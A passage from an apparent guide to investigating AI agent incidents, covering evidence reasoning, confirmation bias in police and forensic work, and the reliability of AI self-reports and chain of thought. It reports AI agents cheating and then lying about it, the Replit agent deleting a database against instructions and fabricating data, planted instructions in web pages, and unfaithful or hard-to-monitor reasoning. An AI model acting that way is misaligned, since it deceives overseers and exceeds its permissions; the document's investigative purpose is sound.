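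Heuer suggests that analysts may not see the evidence they expect because the event did not happen, it cannot be observed, someone is concealing it, or nobody has looked. His main example is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which came after American intelligence agencies had reported no indication of testing in the near term. If India was hiding its preparations, the agencies could expect to see about as little as if it had no plans, so the lack of signs was weak evidence against a test. Before writing "there is no evidence that", Heuer advises, analysts should ask whether they could realistically expect to see any if the hypothesis were true.

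If the only record of an agent's actions is a log that the agent could edit, investigators may find no evidence of concealment there either because the agent concealed nothing or because it concealed its actions successfully. The lack of evidence would better support the first explanation if investigators had compared the log with a mail server's records and found that they matched.

A developer's refusal to share records is evidence of fault only if a developer at fault would be more likely to refuse than one that was not. A developer might refuse because the records would show that it was at fault, but it might also have an innocent reason, such as customer confidentiality or lawyers who refuse every request while a court case is possible.

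A developer's refusal to share records is stronger evidence of fault if it normally shares them, so investigators should find out how it answered similar requests before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators start with a 50% probability that the developer was at fault. If it would refuse 90% of the time when at fault and 80% of the time when not, a refusal raises that probability only to 53%. If it normally shares such records, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and a refusal would raise the probability to 86%.

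When a developer refuses access to records, investigators can offer terms that address its stated reason. If the developer cites customer privacy, for example, investigators can ask for a copy with the personal details removed. Refusing that offer is harder to explain on privacy grounds, so it is stronger evidence of fault, though the developer may have other innocent reasons that it hasn't mentioned. It would be unfair to developers with real obligations to treat every refusal as an admission, but if refusals carried no weight, a developer that was at fault would be safest refusing.

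### What an empty search shows

Investigators often search many sessions for a kind of behaviour and find no instance of it. Suppose they want to know how often the company's agent forwards confidential files. They read 300 sessions drawn at random from 100,000 and find no forwarded files.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random sessions contain no case is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For large samples, it is close to a simple fraction:

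*95% upper limit ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 sessions, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the investigators would have had less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. But the behaviour could still have occurred in as many as 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions. To reduce the limit to 0.1%, they would need to read about 3,000 random sessions and still find nothing.

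The likelihood ratio shows how much such a search counts against a particular hypothesis. If the agent never forwarded files, the search would certainly find nothing. If it forwarded files in 1 in 100 sessions, 300 random sessions would contain no case about 5% of the time. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would contain none 97% of the time. The empty search is therefore strong evidence against a common fault but almost none against a very rare one.

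The rule also requires independent sessions. If 100 clean sessions continued from 20 summaries, as in the inbox experiment, and the summary largely determined the outcome, the limit would be closer to 15% (3/20) than to 3% (3/100).

The calculation fails when investigators choose sessions by keyword. A search for "confidential", for example, would miss an agent that forwarded a file without using the word. If investigators read 300 of the matching sessions, picked at random, and find nothing wrong, the 1% limit applies only to sessions that contain the word. Keyword searches are still a good way to find cases quickly, but to estimate how common the behaviour is, investigators also need to read a random sample of all sessions.

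A detector that misses cases causes a similar problem, even if it scans a random sample. Investigators may use an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads and summarises evidence, because it can review many more sessions than people can. Suppose it flags nothing in 3,000 random sessions. The upper limit is 0.1% if the agent catches every case, but 0.5% if it catches only one in five. In general, the upper limit is 3/*n* divided by the share of true cases that the detector catches.

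Investigators can estimate the share of cases a detector misses by mixing known cases into the sessions it searches. If it catches all of 50 known cases, its miss rate could still be up to 6%, the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three. But the known cases may be easier to spot than the unknown ones, especially if an agent has tried to hide what it did. If the detector never recognises well-hidden cases, it will find none of them even if there are hundreds.

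### Reporting confidence and gaps

A report should separate observations from inferences, so that readers who reject an explanation can still use the facts. Schuurman treats fact-gathering and analysis as separate stages of an air safety investigation. He also advises against emotional words, preferring "accident" to "crash". Similarly, investigators should write that the agent "forwarded" the file rather than "leaked" or "stole" it, because those words suggest a cause or a motive.

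Each claim then needs its own confidence level. Suppose the investigators of the forwarded file find no copy of the page, and the developer refuses to give them the agent's reasoning. Their main findings might look like this:

| Claim | Type | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the file to an outside address | Observation | High | The mail server's log, which the agent could not edit |
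| No user asked it to | Inference | Moderate | The prompt log contains no request, but nobody has confirmed that it captured every message |
| A planted instruction caused the agent to send the file | Inference | Undetermined | No copy of the page survives, and the website purges all such pages |
| The agent's reasoning is unavailable | Gap | High | The developer's written refusal, with its stated reason |

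The entry for the missing reasoning, like one for a lost log, should include the question that the gap leaves unanswered, which here is whether the agent mentioned an instruction from the page.

Words such as "high" and "moderate" need definitions. Heuer notes that "probably true" could mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. Investigators can prevent this ambiguity by giving a range for each term at the start of the report. They should also explain how easily new evidence could change a figure. For example, they put the probability of the planted instruction at 49%, but a surviving copy of the page would move it to 98% or 9%, depending on what it showed, so they should have little confidence in the estimate.

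"Undetermined" is a proper result when two explanations are similarly probable and no available test can separate them. Investigators are pressured to name a cause, so they should decide in advance how probable an explanation must be before they report it as the cause. An undetermined finding should list the explanations that remain and those that the evidence has made unlikely, and identify the record that could settle the matter. Including these details also prevents a company from presenting the result as a finding that nobody was at fault.

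A common objection is that these numbers look more precise than they are. No one measured the 0.6 chance that an attacker would remove the page. Yet a figure of 66% looks like a measurement, and readers may remember it long after they have forgotten the guesses behind it. Such estimates can also be unreliable, as they were for the analysts whose four probabilities added up to 177%.

An investigator who writes "probably" is guessing at a probability without stating it. If the report gives a number, such as 0.6, a colleague can dispute it and recalculate the result. Investigators can also measure some likelihoods by running the same model under reconstructed conditions, and they can publish ranges instead of single figures.

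Ranges also show which conclusions depend on the guesses. A sceptical colleague might think planted instructions are rare and start that explanation at 10%, with the other two at 45% each. It would then finish at 30% if the vanished page counts as evidence, and at 17% if the website always purges such pages. Across both sets of starting probabilities, the probability of a planted instruction ranges from 17% to 66%, which is too wide to support a finding. The probability of a user's instruction stays below 5% if the prompt log is as reliable as the investigators assumed. If the log had an even chance of missing a request, that probability would rise from 2% to 15% in the original calculation, and to as much as 30% with the colleague's starting figures. The investigators should therefore check how the log was kept before they tell anyone that no user asked for the file.

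## How do early hypotheses bias findings, and what reduces the bias?

Investigators who favour one explanation tend to interpret the evidence as supporting it, often without noticing. In the forwarded-file case, someone who already blamed the web page might put the chance that an attacker would remove it at 0.9 instead of 0.6. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that support what one already believes. It can lead to tunnel vision, in which a whole investigation fixes on one explanation and neglects the others.

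### How a first explanation shapes an inquiry

Suppose the company's investigators have not yet listed any hypotheses when a senior engineer suggests that a web page tricked the agent into sending the file. The suggestion is reasonable, and they decide to look into it.

An early hypothesis affects what evidence investigators collect. Suppose they suspect that a web page caused an agent's behavior. They copy the agent's browsing records and search web archives for the page, but nobody saves the record of recent changes to the agent's settings, which the company deletes after a week. *Justice at Risk?*, a study of legal decision-making, reports a similar problem at crime scenes, where investigators secured trace evidence differently depending on whether they had been told beforehand that the death was a suicide or a violent one. The damage is lasting because later reviewers can't examine evidence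 that nobody kept.

The explanation then affects how the investigators read ambiguous evidence. The agent's reasoning includes the sentence "I'll send the file as requested". The investigators assume that the request came from the page and record the sentence as support for their explanation. If they had first suspected a user, they could have recorded the same sentence as evidence against the user.

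It also affects the questions they ask. They ask staff whether the websites the agent visited looked odd, but not what instructions staff gave it that week. Such questions limit what investigators hear and can also change how people answer. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects. They led some interrogators to expect a guilty suspect and others an innocent one, regardless of what the suspect had done. Interrogators who expected guilt asked more questions that presumed it and pressed harder for a confession, especially when the suspect was innocent. Neutral observers then thought these interrogators' suspects sounded more defensive.

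Investigators stop searching once an explanation looks complete. In the early 1990s, two children were murdered in very similar ways in the small town of Brooksville, Mississippi. Police briefly considered the real killer, Justin Albert Johnson, in both investigations but pursued other men. Courts wrongly convicted Levon Brooks of one murder and Kennedy Brewer of the other.

Each step seems to confirm the last, but the steps may provide no evidence at all. Suppose the investigators have four ambiguous, independent items, and a neutral reader would be twice as likely to see each as support for the web page explanation if it were true than if it were false. Starting from even odds, four such readings would raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if the investigators would have read every item as support whatever had happened, each reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds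 are still even. Their notes would look the same in both cases, so a colleague who reads only the notes can't tell whether the 94% is justified.

### Experiments on naming a suspect early

In *Prime Suspect* (2009), the legal scholar Barbara O'Brien gave students a mock police file and asked only some of them to name a suspect early on. She then measured which facts they remembered, how they interpreted ambiguous evidence, which lines of enquiry they chose and whom they finally thought guilty. Those who had named a suspect early were biased towards confirming that person's guilt.

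*The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises what seems to be an earlier version of this work, by O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. Halfway through the file, almost all readers named the obvious suspect. The second half introduced another person and the evidence against them was stronger, but readers still tended to suspect the first.

Wastell and colleagues (2012) let students search a virtual crime scene for the culprit. Those who settled on a suspect early did worse. However, the students who reached the right answer also looked for more information that fitted their chosen suspect. Bias therefore does little harm when the first guess happens to be correct. This may be why experience alone doesn't remove it, because investigators whose early guesses are often right have little reason to distrust them.

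Other experiments found weaker effects or none. Fahsing and Ask told some police officers that an arrest had already been made, expecting this to narrow their thinking. In two experiments, those officers did not list significantly fewer hypotheses than the others, though in the first, only one sentence of the case file mentioned the arrest. Findings also differ on which enquiries people choose. *Let's find the evidence* (2010) found that law students preferred incriminating evidence more strongly as the crime became more serious, but in an experiment by O'Brien, seriousness made no clear difference. In Maegherman and colleagues' experiment, law students favoured questions that might clear the suspect.

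### How police officers read the same evidence

Police officers show the bias too. In an article from the Finnish university Åbo Akademi, the psychologist Karl Ask describes officers who learned that a woman at a murder scene had locked the apartment door. Those who knew about threats over the phone thought she locked it to stop the killer from coming back, while those who had heard that she was jealous took it as a sign that she was the killer.

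The statistical results are less clear-cut than this example. Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, gave a homicide case to 50 criminal investigators and 68 students. Some participants first read that the main suspect had a possible motive, while others read that someone else might have committed the crime. This information affected how the students interpreted later evidence. Its effect on the investigators depended on how much they disliked uncertainty. Those with a strong need for a definite answer noticed fewer inconsistencies in the case if they had read about the motive, but more if they had read about another possible culprit.

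Ask and Granhag reported clearer results in 2007. Experienced investigators who had read a case that implied guilt rated further incriminating evidence as more reliable than exonerating evidence. They held to their first belief more firmly under time pressure. This matters for AI incidents because logs that expire within a day put investigators under time pressure just as they are forming their first hypotheses.

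Some evidence is easier to reinterpret than other evidence. In an experiment that Ask, Rebelius and Granhag published in 2008, police recruits judged a witness who had seen the suspect from 10 metres away. Recruits whose theory the witness supported thought this was close enough to see what a person looks like, while those whose theory the witness contradicted thought it was too far for a reliable identification. The recruits found DNA evidence harder to dismiss. An agent's chain of thought is probably more like the witness's account than the DNA, since investigators can call it sincere or misleading to fit their theory, while a mail server's timestamp is harder to reinterpret.

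Small effects can also add up over a case. Charman and colleagues (2017) gave police officers incriminating, exonerating or neutral evidence about a suspect, then four ambiguous items: an alibi, an informant's testimony, a handwriting comparison and a sketch of the culprit. According to FIU News, officers who initially believed more strongly in the suspect's guilt were more likely to believe the informant and to see a resemblance in the sketch and the handwriting. Even officers who were first given exonerating evidence thought guilt more likely after reviewing all four ambiguous items.

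The bias may be stronger for some initial hypotheses than for others. Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) found it in police trainees who started with a theory of guilt, but not in those who started with a theory of innocence. An AI inquiry could have a similar imbalance. Staff who believe that a model schemed against its users might defend that idea more stubbornly than colleagues who believe the cause was a software fault defend theirs. The reverse might be true at a company whose product is at stake.

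Nearly all these experiments used short written cases. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, object that most research on the bias has people draw conclusions from a few items of evidence, unlike a real police investigation or intelligence analysis. Ask expresses a similar reservation about his own work. The experiments show that trained investigators have the bias, but not how often it changes the result of a real inquiry. People on a long case have more chances to correct a mistake, but also more time to become attached to it.

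### Fingerprint experts and misleading context

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners during their normal work. The examiners had an average of 17 years' experience and had agreed months earlier to be tested at an unannounced time. A colleague showed each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Each pair actually came from a real case about five years earlier, in which the same examiner had declared it a match. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

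The researchers told the examiners to ignore the background and judge only the prints. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, a fourth said there was too little information to decide, and only one kept the original decision.

Five people are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, and the story about the FBI was unusually strong. Dror and colleagues acknowledge both limits, but argue that even one reversal in five would be serious for criminal justice. The study also had no comparison group that re-examined its old cases without a misleading story, so some of the reversals could be ordinary inconsistency, although that seems unlikely to explain four out of five.

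A 2009 experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim tested how context affects a second examiner who is checking the first one's work. Context influenced both fingerprint specialists and people with no training, though it influenced the specialists less. It also made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. Such reluctance may lead an examiner to miss a guilty person, which is the opposite of the FBI's error in the Madrid case, where it identified an innocent one.

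### The Brandon Mayfield misidentification

The main account of that error is the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). After bombs killed about 200 people in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. A computer search of the FBI's database produced 20 candidates. An examiner compared their prints with the one from the bag and decided it belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and a unit chief agreed.

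The prints really were unusually similar, with as many as ten points (places where a ridge ends or splits) in nearly the same arrangement. The search had made such a coincidence more likely. The true source was not in the database, so the computer found the closest wrong matches among millions of prints. A search through millions of AI transcripts could likewise find a session that closely fits the investigators' theory but has nothing to do with the incident.

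The examiners then reasoned backwards from Mayfield's clear prints and "found" further features in the blurred print from the bag that were not there. They relied on tiny details such as pores, which can vary between two prints from the same finger, and discounted details that did not match. The whole upper left part of the print did not match Mayfield's, so they attributed it to a separate touch, perhaps by someone else.

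Under the FBI's rules, a single difference should have excluded Mayfield unless the examiners had a valid explanation for it. The Inspector General accepted that their explanations for several other differences were individually plausible, but found that the identification depended on too many of them. Investigators of AI incidents could watch for the same problem. If a theory depends on a log being lost, a clock being wrong and a witness being mistaken, each of these may be believable, but all three together are much less likely.

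On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory's comparison of the prints was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident" in the match. The FBI then sent an examiner to Madrid to explain it. Agents had meanwhile put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance but had found nothing that specifically linked him to the attacks. They arrested him on 6 May, after journalists began to ask about an American suspect. On 19 May Spanish police identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. A court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

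Irrelevant information about Mayfield probably made the laboratory less willing to reconsider its mistake. He was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. The examiners did not know this when they made the match, so it can't have caused the original error. They knew by the time of the Spanish result, and one admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless figure from American advertising. The Inspector General concluded that these facts contributed to the failure to reconsider, but less than the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own examiners.

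The review did not find compelling evidence that the FBI's checking procedure had introduced bias, although the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. One reason was that an independent, court-appointed expert also agreed with the match. That seems a weak reason, because the court had asked him to review the FBI's identification, so he too knew what others had concluded. He had no colleague to defer to, but he could still have expected to find a match. The second FBI examiner declined an interview and had not been required to record how he reached his decision, so it's hard to know what influenced him.

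### Institutional pressures

Confirmation bias begins in individual judgement, but organisations can make it worse, as Keith Findley and Michael Scott argue in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (2006). Police have limited time and face pressure from victims, journalists and politicians to make an arrest. Prosecutors depend on the evidence that police chose to collect, and seldom learn when they have convicted an innocent person. Courts are reluctant to reopen a case once a jury has decided it. Findley and Scott also blame some official training and rules, such as interrogation methods that assume the suspect is guilty.

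*Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) describes how prosecutors' careers can depend on convictions. Some offices required a written explanation after an acquittal but not after a conviction. O'Brien also tested how such incentives affect judgement by telling some participants that other people would judge them on how persuasively they argued against a suspect. These participants found the evidence more compelling than the remaining participants did, so preparing to persuade other people had affected their own beliefs.

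Staff at AI developers may face similar pressures after an incident. A product team might want a cause it can repair before the next release, and a safety researcher might hope for one that confirms earlier warnings. A company that has told customers an outside attacker was responsible will find it awkward to discover a fault in its own settings. It would help to keep the people who write public statements separate from those who test hypotheses, and to avoid naming a cause in the first statement.

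### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

O'Brien's second experiment in *Prime Suspect* provides the most encouraging evidence that this bias can be reduced. After some students had named a suspect, she asked them to write down arguments for that person's innocence. They showed no more bias than students who had not named a suspect early. Asking other students to name two additional suspects did not help. Perhaps they could add names without questioning their first choice, whereas arguing for the suspect's innocence made students look for weaknesses in it.

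A recent test with police was less successful. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers a real Dutch wrongful conviction case. They asked some officers to concentrate on a suspect and others to reconstruct events from the evidence. They also encouraged some to verify their ideas and others to try to disprove them. These instructions did not make the officers' ratings of the innocent man's guilt more accurate, though Lenz and colleagues saw signs of more objective reasoning. They leave open whether longer training would turn this into more accurate conclusions. A sentence of advice in an investigators' handbook is therefore unlikely to be enough to correct the bias.

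Listing alternatives seems to work better when investigators have to compare them. In 2018, Eric Rassin tested a pen-and-paper form that asked people to consider how well the same evidence supported different hypotheses, and it showed promise against tunnel vision. In an experiment by Haas and colleagues (2015), a checklist for evaluating evidence appeared to improve students' reasoning and reduce their bias. These results are more favourable than those from the experiments on ACH. The difference may come from what the researchers measured, because a person can become less biased without becoming better at estimating probabilities.

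Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information. The examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene and records the result, without seeing anything from the suspect. The examiner then receives further information in stages and may change the earlier analysis, but must record each change and the reason for it. In *The forensic confirmation bias*, Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) use the Mayfield case to argue for reforms of this kind.

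The FBI has adopted the central step of unmasking. Its examiners must finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at any known print, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). This prevents the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case, or at least leaves a record of it. The review documents the change in procedure but does not report a measured fall in errors. The case for unmasking still rests mainly on experiments that show the harm from misleading context.

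Writing down predictions before looking at the evidence follows similar logic and takes little effort. It prevents investigators from deciding afterwards that they had expected a result all along. But it remains a recommendation, because researchers have yet to show that it makes criminal or AI investigations more accurate.

A second team offers little protection against bias if it knows the first team's theory. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked independent crime analysts to review a realistic case. Those who knew the investigators' working hypothesis were influenced by it, and analysts with about seven years' experience did no better than those with seven months'. The second team should receive the evidence without the first team's conclusions.

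After a wrongful conviction, the Netherlands introduced official critics, or devil's advocates, into major investigations. Investigators interviewed by Groenendaal and Helsloot (2015) said the critics gave sound advice but did not fundamentally change the direction of cases. They couldn't say whether the reform had prevented any wrongful convictions. Salet and Terpstra (2014) found that some critics wanted to be detectives themselves or to stay on good terms with colleagues, which made it harder for them to stay independent.

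Outside reviewers may do better with a structured task. Jones and colleagues (2008) gave some investigators a review tool with headings such as crime scene management and house-to-house enquiries. These investigators reviewed a closed murder case better than those without the tool. The tool may have helped because of its content, or only because it slowed them down.

English police have a legal duty to follow enquiries that point away from a suspect. The duty applies while they are collecting evidence, and most of the other safeguards come too late to affect that stage. Its effect on accuracy has not been measured. O'Brien's results suggest that general appeals to fairness are not enough, since telling students that others would judge the quality of their process made no difference to their bias. A duty probably has more effect if someone checks which enquiries the investigators carried out.

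### Should investigators start without a hypothesis?

Investigators could reduce the bias by collecting the facts before forming a theory. Experiments support this approach. O'Brien's students did better when nobody asked them for an early suspect, and students at the virtual crime scene did worse when they settled on one early. Writing down a list of hypotheses may also make investigators feel obliged to defend ideas they had only briefly considered. The list can only include explanations they have already thought of, which is a serious limit when an AI agent does something new.

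But O'Brien gave every student the same complete case file. Investigators of a real incident have to decide what evidence to collect, often before the logs expire, and they can't make that choice without assumptions. An investigator who claims to have no theory may ask for the agent's logs from the hour before the file left the company. In doing so, the investigator assumes that the cause lies within that hour, and would miss an instruction that a user had put in the agent's memory file three weeks earlier.

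Investigators can also start from a wrong idea they didn't deliberately choose, as the responders to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face did. Stating a hypothesis lets colleagues try to disprove it. O'Brien's students who named a suspect and then argued for that person's innocence did as well as those who named no one, so the harm seems to come from leaving an early idea unchallenged.

The objection does justify waiting to commit to a hypothesis. Investigators can list several kinds of cause without ranking them, and read some material chosen without regard to any hypothesis.

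### Safeguards in an AI inquiry

The table applies each safeguard to the forwarded file.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | In an AI inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Write down predictions | Recommended | Before opening the transcript, record what it should contain if a web page, a user or the agent's own choice was the cause |
| Argue against the favoured hypothesis | Reduced bias in O'Brien's students; related instructions did not improve accuracy in Lenz and colleagues' test | Ask whoever most suspects the web page to write the best case that it had no effect |
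| Compare alternatives | Promising when people rate the same evidence under each one; naming extra suspects did not help | Rate each log entry under every hypothesis, not just the leading one |
| Control the order of context | The FBI uses it for fingerprints; the support is mostly indirect | Have a reader describe the agent's actions before seeing the developer's explanation or press reports |
| Use separate teams | Analysts who knew the working hypothesis were influenced by it | Give both teams the raw records, and let them compare notes only after each has written its findings |
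| Bring in an outside reviewer | A structured tool improved reviews of one murder case; Dutch critics had modest effects | Let the reviewer request records and choose transcripts, not just comment on a draft |
| Follow lines that point elsewhere | A legal duty for English police, with no measured effect | Reserve a fixed share of hours for enquiries that could disprove the leading explanation, and report the results |

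Someone reading a transcript can't judge whether an agent broke a rule without knowing the rule, so they should have the agent's instructions, tools and permissions from the start. The team can withhold the suspected cause, the damage that followed and any label, such as "deceptive", that an earlier reader attached. It can reveal these later and ask the reader to record any change of mind.

Investigators can expose a false pattern by reading a random sample of transcripts alongside those they selected by keyword. Suppose they suspect that web pages caused an agent to leak files, and they read 400 sessions in which it had opened a page. In 12 of these, or 3%, the agent forwarded a confidential file. Those 12 cases could look like strong support for the suspicion even if the agent forwarded such files just as often in a random sample.

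The investigators then draw 400 sessions at random from all the agent's work. The agent opened a web page in 200 of them, and it forwarded a confidential file in 6 of those 200. It also forwarded a file in 6 of the 200 sessions with no web page. The rate is 3% in both groups, so opening a page does not seem to make the behaviour more common. With only six cases in each group, the true rate in either could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, so a moderate effect is still possible. A page could also have caused the one incident under investigation. But the 12 sessions from the first search no longer support that explanation, and the investigators should look for a cause that sessions with and without web pages share.

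The team should draw the random sample before reading the selected transcripts, and record how it drew the sample, so that no one can redraw it after an inconvenient result. It can also mix the two sets and remove the labels, so that readers don't know which transcripts someone chose because they looked suspicious.

Analysis agents need similar precautions, because an investigator can pass on a theory in the prompt. An agent told to find evidence of a malicious web page will probably return the passages that best fit that theory, and may leave out a user request two lines earlier that could also explain the behavior. The investigator could more neutrally ask for every action that involved a confidential file and everything the agent under investigation had read beforehand. The team can then run separate searches for the best evidence for and against each hypothesis. If the searches use the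 same model, they may share its blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked independently. Someone should still read a sample of the original transcripts, including sessions in which the analysis agent found nothing.

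## Can the AI system's own account be trusted?

An agent that has caused an incident will usually answer questions about it fluently and in the first person. AI Investigations advises responders to preserve the records before asking the agent why it acted, because the answer can contaminate both the record and the responders' memory of events. Its playbook treats whatever the agent writes as evidence to be checked rather than accepted as testimony.

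### Why an explanation is not a memory

A language model generates text from what is in its context window and keeps no separate record of why it took an earlier action. When someone asks "why did you do that?", the model writes a likely continuation of the session so far, or of whatever remains after compaction. A different model given the same transcript could produce an equally convincing answer, even though it had no part in the event.

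The model's explanation may still be correct, because the model can reread its earlier reasoning if that is still in the context, and it has the same tendencies as when it acted. But the explanation alone doesn't show whether the model has identified the real cause or made up a plausible one.

An AI system's answer can change with the wording of the question. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues gave the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking a guessing game with unreliable clues. The model often cheated by reading the file that held the secret number. When they asked it afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it answered yes in 16 of 20 runs. It never answered yes when they described the episode from outside and asked the same question. In another version, they posed as auditors who had no logs and warned that illegitimate solutions would lead to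 disqualification. The model invented an account of an honest search in 4 of those 20 runs.

The form of the question also affects which motive seems to matter. In a second test, Kimi K2.5 was improving a fundraising email when it found that the company's main client used the product to track an ethnic minority. It often added a warning to the investors. When it had to justify its edits, it cited investor protection in 97% of these runs and human rights in 72%. When it had to rank five motives, it put human rights first most often. After 70 such runs, Singh and colleagues also asked the model what about emailing the investor had made it want to disclose. It chose the option about protecting the investor all 70 times. They count this as support for their other findings, but the wording of the question already implied that the investor mattered, and the options included only one other specific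 reason.

Leading questions affect people too. A witness may absorb a detail from an interviewer and later recall it as their own. But a human witness has memories that formed before the interview, and the interviewer can't make them forget the first question before asking the second. With an AI agent, an investigator can copy the session many times and ask each copy a differently worded question, so that no question influences the answer to another.

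Investigators could also ask some copies of the agent about something that never happened. For example, they could ask a copy why it ignored a stop message in a session where nobody sent one. If it gives reasons anyway, the agent's reasons for ignoring a real message deserve little weight.

Developers may be able to make self-reports more reliable. OpenAI has experimented with "confessions", in which a model reports after its main answer whether it followed its instructions or cut corners. The training rewards the confession solely for honesty, so the model can admit a violation without losing the reward for its original answer. OpenAI found that confessions were very likely to be accurate, and that most errors came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. But the training requires judging whether a confession is honest, which is hardest when nobody else has noticed the violation.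 Confessions also cover whether the model broke a rule, which is easier to check than why it did so.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which he had told to make no changes without permission. He said the agent deleted his database anyway, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it "panicked" and called its action a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

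The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, would not work. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called recovery impossible because every version of the database was gone, but that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data "manually", so the exact method is unclear.

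Lemkin could have checked the claim without the agent's help. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback reverses database changes. According to the same passage, a rollback also discards the agent's conversation context from after the saved state. Restoring the data could therefore erase part of the evidence of how it was lost, so investigators should export the conversation first.

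Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. To tell which, an investigator would check whether the guide or a working rollback command was in the agent's context. If neither was, the agent may have guessed. Nobody has published the full session.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. He also said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Much of the rest of the story depends on Lemkin's account.

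| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the live database | Lemkin and Masad both say so |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes | Lemkin's account and screenshots; Masad acknowledged the complaint but published no record of the instructions |
| The agent said recovery was impossible | Lemkin's account |
| Recovery was possible | Lemkin's account, Masad's statement about backups and Replit's guide |
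| The agent fabricated reports and user data | Lemkin's account |
| The agent panicked | The agent's own words |

SFist reports that the agent fabricated data after the deletion, in an attempt to cover it up. If the agent had already been inventing data before the deletion, the fabrication would be poor evidence that it was trying to hide the deletion. Timestamps from the session or the database could settle when the fabrication began.

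The agent's false claim about recovery may also have distorted public accounts. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, describes "permanent data loss", although Lemkin reported that the data had been recovered.

### Does the chain of thought show what drove an answer?

The model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so this text, unlike a later explanation, can influence the action. But it can still omit factors that influenced the action. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

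In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it on average 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

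The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Agents get much of their information from tools rather than from the user, and the chain of thought seems to be less complete when it deals with information from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models. They put an identically worded clue about a person's preferences, such as their politics, in either the user's message or a tool result. They then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had a chain of thought that recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

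All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the clue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated it. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

This is a problem for investigators who suspect a planted instruction, since such instructions usually reach an agent through its tools. The rates may not hold in a real incident, because Gema and colleagues tested preferences rather than malicious commands and used a single tool call that they had written in advance. The rates also depended on which AI model judged the chains of thought, although a second judge found the same overall pattern.

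The newest commercial models may give investigators less reasoning to read. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects developers' disclosures about monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra and said the model could do far more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" than monitoring its earlier models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. These disclosures rely mainly on private tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat.

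A chain of thought can be hard to monitor even when nothing in it is false. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

### What a chain of thought can still establish

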